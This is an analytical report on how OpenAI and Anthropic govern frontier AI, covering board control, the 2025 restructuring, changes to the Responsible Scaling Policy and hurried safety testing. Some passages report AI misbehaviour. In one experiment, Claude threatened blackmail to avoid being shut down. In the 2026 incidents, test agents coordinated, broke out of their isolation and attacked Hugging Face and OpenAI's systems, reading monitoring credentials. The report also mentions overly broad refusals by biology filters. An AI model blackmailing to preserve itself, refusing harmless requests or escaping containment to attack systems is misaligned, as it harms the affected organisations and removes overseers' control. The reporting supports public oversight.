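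### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI soon needed far more money than its donors had given. According to Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk had told his colleagues, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). It said that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars in the coming years. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times their investment for the first round. Any profit above the limits would go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

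The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed documents accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their money. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if that left its investors with nothing. The directors included Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote about what a careful AI project might do.

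Before 2019 the nonprofit's board could stop anything OpenAI did, and donors could stop giving. Afterwards the board had the same legal power, but using it could cost investors and employees a fortune. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, nevertheless cited the limit on profits and the Charter clause as ways of reducing the company's incentive to release something catastrophically dangerous.

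### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Fortune, 2023). Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that there had been no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman told the same court that he was honest and trustworthy.

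In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he thought they should dismiss Altman. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. In one section, he accused Altman of misleading her about the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed new models. Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review. He also said that Altman's removal was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

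Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had some support in the Charter, where OpenAI had written that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. But Sutskever disagreed with her and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Within a week the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

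Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* describes a dispute over the directors' duties. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told Toner that she had violated hers by voting for the dismissal. Under the nonprofit structure, however, her duty was to humanity rather than to shareholders.

During the crisis, OpenAI also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to the kind of merger it described in 2019, but the talks arose from the leadership crisis and led nowhere.

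The episode showed that legal control wasn't enough. The board still had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but it could no longer expect the decision to hold, because everyone knew that employees, with a wealthy partner ready to hire them, could force it to back down. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another such dismissal and writes that the new directors are putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns. The episode doesn't show what would happen if the board tried to block a dangerous model, however. The directors were complaining about Altman's honesty, and they had prepared badly. A better-prepared board might have kept its staff's support.

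Sutskever no longer expects good character to decide who leads. He testified that the person in charge of AGI would most likely be very skilled with power. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job, and that choosing someone for it would be like choosing between politicians.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team over four years. The team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, was meant to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team,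 that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company bought more, the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total. OpenAI also published no account of how it divided its computing power, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the pledge. The public might never have learned of the shortfall if people who had left or were willing to talk to reporters had not complained.

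Outsiders had a similar problem in 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### The conversion of 2025

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that the failed dismissal also led OpenAI to reconsider its legal structure. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes the public criticism that followed and the calls for the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene.

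A nonprofit has no shareholders who can defend its purpose in court, so under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024, and she and California Attorney General Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to change its conversion plan. OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new corporation, and completed the conversion in October 2025.

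The table draws on the attorneys general's terms, OpenAI's *Our structure* and a comparison by the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

| | From 2019 | First plan, 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit's board | No nonprofit oversight | Foundation's board, which appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped, with the foundation holding ordinary shares as well |
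| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Weigh the mission alongside profit | Mission alone on safety and security |
| Power to halt a release | Nonprofit's board and, from 2024, its safety committee | Unclear | Foundation's safety committee |

The safety committee can block a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of the company's mission.

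Before the conversion, the nonprofit's board could stop the company, as it had tried to do in 2023. Now the foundation's board and its safety committee can do so, and the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. On paper this is much better than the first plan, which, according to Not For Private Gain, proposed a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety.

But the foundation's independence is limited. The conditions guarantee only two foundation directors who don't also sit on the company's board, so most of the foundation's directors can help run the company they supervise. The foundation's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board can give up. California would get notice before the foundation agreed to a change of control, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no explicit veto.

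Outsiders can't tell how often the safety committee uses its power. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's failed attempt to overrule the company's leadership in 2023 supports his view.

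OpenAI also stopped mentioning safety in the mission statement it gives in its tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reports that in 2024 the company cut the statement to one sentence saying that AGI should benefit all of humanity. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal of "safely" with the restructuring. The change probably has little legal effect, because California tied the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and to a separate safety duty.

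### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose to enrich themselves. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 conversion. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

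The jury therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for the different claims, and the jury found that any harm to Musk came before them. Such time limits make it harder to hold a developer to its founding purpose, because its structure may change gradually over many years, and by the time a donor is sure that something has gone wrong, it may be too late to sue.

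Musk was also a poor representative of the public. He owned a competitor, xAI, and had once wanted either a majority stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla. The attorneys general have no such conflict of interest, and the verdict did not limit their powers.

### Capital and influence

One reading of this history is that OpenAI's need for capital gradually weakened its safeguards. Its founders promised in 2015 that it would have no obligation to earn a return. It offered investors a limited return in 2019 and removed the limit in 2025. Its leaders could have made each change with good intentions, believing that OpenAI needed the money to stay at the front and could do little for safety if it fell behind.

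The other reading is that OpenAI could have had no influence without the money. A research group funded by about $135 million in donations could not have built the largest models, and Google would have had less competition. The Charter already stated that working on policy and safety alone would be "insufficient". The foundation still controls the company, and OpenAI can still delay a product. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company held back a model that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

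Paul Christiano's decision to join the foundation's board that month also gives this reading some support. While working at OpenAI, he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 to study whether AI models might threaten their makers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) quotes his reasons for returning. He believed that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control if it rose to the challenge, but that neither it nor the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable.

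Directors such as Christiano depend on employees to tell them about problems. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the safety committee and two other oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had abruptly dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They warned that the way it had done so was making their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the safety committee will learn less if employees believe they could lose their jobs for speaking openly.

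The second reading justifies raising money better than it justifies giving up the safeguards. Investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI while their returns were capped, although they might not have provided the much larger sums it wanted later on those terms. The need for capital doesn't explain why OpenAI never appointed anyone to judge whether the Charter's trigger had been met, or why it didn't publish how much computing power its safety researchers received. Both measures would have cost little compared with training a frontier model.

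OpenAI's founders did prevent Google from leading AI unchallenged. But seven former leaders of OpenAI formed Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI, so OpenAI now competes with both of them and Google. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a more crowded race is more dangerous. Altman didn't mention in his 2015 email that people might leave the new lab and use the same argument to start their own.

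## Anthropic: leading in order to raise industry standards

Dario Amodei oversaw research at OpenAI before helping to start Anthropic in 2021. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the founders wanted a different approach to developing safer AI. But a careful new company could directly make only its own models safer, while Google and OpenAI kept building theirs. Amodei expected a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would improve its rivals' behaviour too.

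### How the race to the top should work

Amodei explains the idea in his November 2026 essay. Anthropic publishes technical safety methods that other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals who want to hire them have a reason to match those practices. It also publishes detailed risk analyses, which help the public oversee the industry. Amodei believes these effects make the total danger from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

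His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

The strategy depends on setting an example rather than finishing first. Amodei admits that it works better from the lead, where a company also speeds up the field, and in October he wrote that it was "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. But several companies can be at the frontier at once, and one in third place can still publish its methods and compete for recruits. His examples are therefore a better argument for staying near the front than for being first.

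### What rivals copied

Safety frameworks are the best-known example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei pointed out in June 2025 that all three companies published such policies and gave independent researchers advanced access to their models without being required to.

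The timing fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. The evaluation group now called METR was promoting such policies in 2023, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic probably made that promise easier by showing that a company could write one and stay in business. Only records from inside the other companies could show how much its example mattered.

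OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, before Anthropic published a comparable report with Claude 2 that July. The two companies began outside testing at about the same time, and METR's researchers examined early versions of both GPT-4 and Claude.

The clearest case of copying came recently, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and Altman then publicly promised that OpenAI would accept them too. The case is clear because OpenAI named the practice it was matching. Both promises came before the White House Accord, which, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, doesn't go much further than what leading companies had already promised. But promises are easy to make, and the value of these depends on what the evaluators can see and publish.

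Technical methods spread easily when adopting them takes few resources. In 2023 Anthropic published research using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published work with the same tool in 2024. Anthropic can't take all the credit, though, because another group of researchers had published a similar method shortly before.

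Rivals also follow Anthropic's products quickly. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run software with little supervision. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. OpenAI had taken three months to follow Anthropic's safety framework and Google DeepMind eight, so in this small comparison rivals followed the product at least as quickly as the framework. As with the framework, Anthropic may not have prompted them, since OpenAI and Google were already working on such tools.

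### Recruits, customers and the public

The evidence about recruits comes mainly from Amodei, who has an interest in the conclusion. Competition for recruits could plausibly raise standards, because a small number of researchers can choose among several employers. But it rewards only practices that recruits notice and value, and it draws cautious people away from the companies that most need them. When Jan Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in 2024, he could no longer argue for caution from inside OpenAI. The effect of his move on safety depends on whether he influences OpenAI more by working for a competitor than he did as an employee.

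Customers sometimes reward less cautious developers. Anthropic's models refuse many harmless questions about biology because the company wants its filters to miss as few dangerous ones as possible. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors sometimes use their looser rules as a selling point. He called this "very painful". About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in late 2025, according to CBS News. These customers have good reason to pay for a reliable model, but gain almost nothing from a filter that stops somebody else from making a weapon.

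Published risk reports let outsiders check a company's reasoning. METR, for example, questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's reports while agreeing that the risk was low. Anthropic has also published unflattering experiments. In one, researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email, and it threatened to expose an employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies did the same, and said it later changed Claude so that it no longer attempted blackmail.

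But a company that writes a report also chooses its subject. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told reporters that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present dangers such as military use. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), other experts say the companies appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

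### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's framework matters most to the race to the top because it originally included a promise to pause training. The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required better protection against theft and misuse for more capable models. Anthropic would pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could prepare these safeguards. The framework allowed for loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI.

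Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. In a footnote to the second version, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own model would then add little extra risk. OpenAI put a similar exception in its framework in April 2025. Anthropic's framework also came before OpenAI's, so anyone who credits Anthropic with spreading the frameworks should consider whether it also helped to spread the exception.

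The policy did affect Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. But the policy did not firmly bind Anthropic, which could change the rules just before they applied. About a week before the release of Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders.

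Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead and judged the risk of catastrophe serious. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It had also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments hadn't made similar rules for everyone, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

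The argument about less careful rivals fits the 2013 race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But Anthropic already knew it had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, blames the companies for the race. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He said that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety.

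Anthropic supported some regulation, so Tegmark's criticism is too broad if he means that it never tried. The change still weakens the race to the top, because rivals can't match a promise that no longer exists and have less reason to believe that Anthropic would stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, that belief can lead a close competitor to stop as well. Under version 3, Anthropic would be least likely to pause when the race is close, which is also when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

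Anthropic also makes many of the judgements itself. Version 3.1 requires a full external review when the company has significantly redacted a risk report on a highly capable model. Anthropic decides whether a report meets these conditions, though it may consult its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of its directors.

### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic's defenders can also point to choices that cost it money. These choices are better evidence of care than statements are, but their weight depends on what the company knew about the cost when it made them and what else it gained.

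In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, which quickly became the world's best-known AI product. Anthropic waited until March 2023 to release Claude, when the gap between it and what the public could already use had narrowed.

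Anthropic may have given up the chance to be first in a huge market. Nobody can say whether an early Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. Hardly anyone in 2022 expected a chatbot to be so successful, so the sacrifice probably looked smaller then. Anthropic was also a young research company that had little experience selling products and lacked the computing power to serve millions of people. It might have waited for those reasons even without safety concerns.

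Whatever its motive, Anthropic held back from starting the rush to release chatbots, but OpenAI released ChatGPT within months and Google hurried to respond with Bard. This supports the narrower version of the claim that somebody will build AI anyway. It also shows how little rivals can learn from private restraint, since Anthropic explained its decision publicly only after ChatGPT had appeared, when nobody could follow its example.

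### Restricting Mythos in 2026

Anthropic had a more obvious lead to lose in 2026. Amodei says that in February it first had Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at breaking into computers. It didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, a small group of partners could use Mythos Preview for cyber defence. Amodei argues that many companies were able to secure their systems before such models became common, and that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

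Four months without general sales probably cost Anthropic real money. But a very large model is expensive to run, so a company short of computing power gives up less by serving only a few customers. News of a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising. Mowshowitz doesn't think Amodei's costly decisions were secret schemes, but he believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make them.

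The restriction also applied to sales, not to Anthropic's own use of the models. A developer can keep using a model in its research while outsiders wait, so delaying a release need not slow its progress towards the next model. The Mythos decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost to prevent misuse, but weaker evidence that it will slow development.

OpenAI behaved similarly, though not necessarily because of Anthropic. In February, before the public knew about Mythos Preview, it announced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted users fewer restrictions. It widened the programme in April, a week after Anthropic announced its restricted release, and in September it limited the most powerful cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Delaying wider access gave defenders more time but could not keep the capability rare. By October, according to *I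 take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic was warning that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses.

Even the June release was contentious. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House identified a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government then placed export controls on the company's most advanced models. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) notes the irony that Anthropic had spent six months warning about AI before the White House shut down its flagship models. Anthropic later persuaded officials to lift the controls. The disagreement shows why a developer shouldn't be the only judge of when its safeguards are ready.

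### The dispute with the Department of War

In an October 2025 statement, Anthropic described a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The two sides then disagreed over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department rejected Anthropic's terms as an infringement on its authority, and the talks broke down. In February 2026, the department declared the company a threat to the American supply chain and blacklisted it. Anthropic sued, and the case was still active in September, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*.

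Anthropic risked more than the value of one contract. A supply-chain designation can frighten away other companies that work for the military, and a hostile government can badly damage a company that needs data centres, chips and permission to export its products. Amodei wrote that the public stand could have seriously harmed Anthropic's future.

The refusal also won Anthropic many admirers, Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart, and the dispute gave safety-minded recruits a reason to prefer Anthropic. But the company could not have counted on these gains when it refused, and the possible losses were much larger, so a desire for publicity is a poor explanation of the refusal.

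Hours after the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military's classified networks. It said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI amended the terms. Anthropic's example may have made OpenAI more careful about the wording, but it also gave OpenAI an opening to take the work, since a customer that dislikes one developer's conditions can usually go to another.

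The dispute shows that Anthropic will defend limits on how people use its models even if it loses a lot by doing so. It gives little evidence of whether the company will skip tests or slow down when a rival is close behind.

### Export controls and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic has long asked the United States to restrict exports of advanced computer chips to China. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called strict controls a crucial step towards securing American leadership. Amodei argues that the controls let democracies negotiate with China on AI safety from a position of strength. He says that supporting them has caused trouble with business partners on whom Anthropic depends. Anthropic also refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, including those that operate through other countries.

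These policies lose Anthropic sales and goodwill, but they also help it commercially. Having fewer chips makes it harder for Chinese developers to build cheap competitors. In July 2026 a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that performed almost as well as the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics accused the company of protecting its own closed models, and Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban.

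Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, and Amodei believes that Anthropic is still the only frontier developer that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Anthropic adopted this policy in September 2025, so by his account a year of setting an example has persuaded no leading competitor to do the same. The race to the top seems to work less well when following the leader means turning customers away.

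David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit oneself, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Anthropic's worries were sincere. He also reported that Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme about AI risk, considered the company's position hypocritical.

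Sacks's theory fits the export controls, where Anthropic's interests and stated principles align. It fits the Pentagon dispute much less well, because a company hoping to capture its regulators has strong reason to avoid antagonising the government. A company can also be both sincere and self-interested, so outsiders can best judge Anthropic's motives from cases where its principles and interests conflict.

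### The exchange between Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026, after critics attacked a draft AI bill that the company had shared with Congress. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the campaign group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic's response still didn't address the central issue. He listed nine things the company had done in the past year that seemed inconsistent with its calls for caution. Amodei replied at length two days later. Mowshowitz gives Calvin's list and summarises Amodei's answers.

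| Calvin's point | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business that began before his call for pacing |
| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends heavily on computing power to speed up its AI research | The same |
| Version 3 of its scaling policy dropped its own commitments to slow or stop | The company needed flexibility |
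| It created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models | The same |
| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as misconfiguration, and later retracted this | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| It commented after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place" | The same |
| Its draft bill would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model | The same |

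Amodei answered by listing nine of his own decisions that he said had been costly and had made AI safer. Besides the Mythos restriction, the Pentagon dispute, export controls and the ban on Chinese-controlled customers, he named Anthropic's strict biological filters and its long public reports. He also cited its contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, its role in passing SB 53, a California AI safety law, and a June essay in which he argued that the government should be able to block the release of a model. That month Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and bring in external evaluators.

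He didn't claim that these choices proved good motives, and he accepted that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Some details are also open to question. Amodei says Anthropic wanted SB 53 to be stronger than it was, but Mowshowitz recalls in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the company had used the case for light regulation to argue against an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

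The bigger problem is that the two lists address different questions. Four of Calvin's points concern how fast Anthropic is developing AI, and most of the rest concern what could make it slow down or stop. Amodei's list shows that the company gives up money and political favour, but nothing on it slows the company's research. The closest item is the Mythos decision, which delayed a release. Anthropic did delay a training run in autumn 2026, but that isn't on Amodei's list.

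Amodei's defence of the first four items is therefore weak. Chips, computing power and automated research are ordinary business for a frontier developer, but they also make the race fast. Anthropic began this work before he called for pacing, but that doesn't explain why it should continue the work at the same rate afterwards. His appeal to flexibility is also weak, because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do, and flexibility makes that harder to predict.

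He argues more convincingly that a company of Anthropic's size will make mistakes, and he took responsibility for the last three items. But all three errors favoured Anthropic, and honest mistakes would sometimes go against it. Each error made its models look less dangerous, justified its place at the front or weakened outside control.

Calvin's list doesn't say who made the remark about second place, and the remark's original source is unclear. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO warns AI needs safeguards after Trump meeting* doesn't include it among Amodei's comments to reporters after the Accord meeting. In those comments, he repeated President Trump's line that "whoever wins AI, wins" and said the United States could win safely if everyone worked together, but he was talking about competition between countries, not companies. Still, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the episode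 better and didn't deny that someone at the company had made the remark.

Taken literally, the remark contradicts his concession that a company can raise standards without leading. A developer that believed it could do nothing for safety from second place would also be unable to use its lead to be cautious, because it would have to speed up whenever a rival came close.

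## Shortened safety tests and the agent incidents of 2026

Critics say that a developer that speeds up whenever a rival comes close takes the time from safety work. To prove this in a particular case, they would have to show that pressure from a rival created a deadline, that the developer skipped a precaution to meet it, and that the precaution would have prevented some harm. Otherwise, the developer may have been careless for reasons unrelated to competition, or the precaution may have been useless. Reports from 2024 and 2025 contain good evidence of hurry but little evidence of harm. AI systems did real damage in the incidents of 2026, but the published investigations don't show that hurry was the cause.

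### Hurried tests and missing reports

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had limited the model's safety tests to about a week to keep to its launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google, and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. The system card OpenAI published in August rated persuasion a medium risk, low enough for release under its framework.

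In that case a rival's schedule plausibly determined the deadline, and testers had less time as a result. It is harder to establish that this caused harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company cut GPT-4o's tests short to beat Google and that the model encouraged their son. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Even if the parents are right that testing was rushed, a longer round of the same tests might have missed the fault. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in very long conversations, and tests that use short exchanges would not reveal this.

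In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can cover more in a day than people can in a week, but they check only for problems that somebody has already thought of.

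Other developers were late with their reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. In July, Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, which published a card the following month. Until a report is published, outsiders can't check the developer's tests of a model that is already in use, though a missing report doesn't prove that the developer skipped them.

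Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. A release like Grok 4's would probably break the law now.

In 2024 people worried that a developer would sell a model before finding its faults, but in 2026 several models did damage while developers were still testing them. Longer testing would not have prevented that damage without better containment.

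### Exceptions for a rival's release

Developers have also made allowances for competition in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 exception lets it relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

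Anthropic's exception of October 2024 was broader in one way, since it could apply before the rival had released anything. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the United States government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The test in Meta's framework, published the same month, is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that another model already poses counts for less.

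All these provisions assume that a second dangerous model adds little to the danger from the first. This is reasonable for misuse, because a criminal who can already download an unguarded model gains little from another of equal ability. A developer that keeps its filters would then protect almost nobody while inconveniencing its customers.

Each poorly controlled model adds to the risk of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With one such model the chance of disaster is 10%, and with two it is 19%, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. A rival's carelessness is therefore no reason for a developer to relax the controls meant to stop its own systems from escaping or deceiving it.

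The exceptions also require a developer to judge a rival whose safeguards it may know little about. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower its standards, but if it did lower them, a competitor with a similar exception could respond by lowering its standards too.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cites such an exception in its account of the 2026 incidents. Both had left safeguards off to measure what their models could do without them.

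### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software by running tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out a task on their own using tools such as a computer's command line. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared system and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it now sells.

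According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

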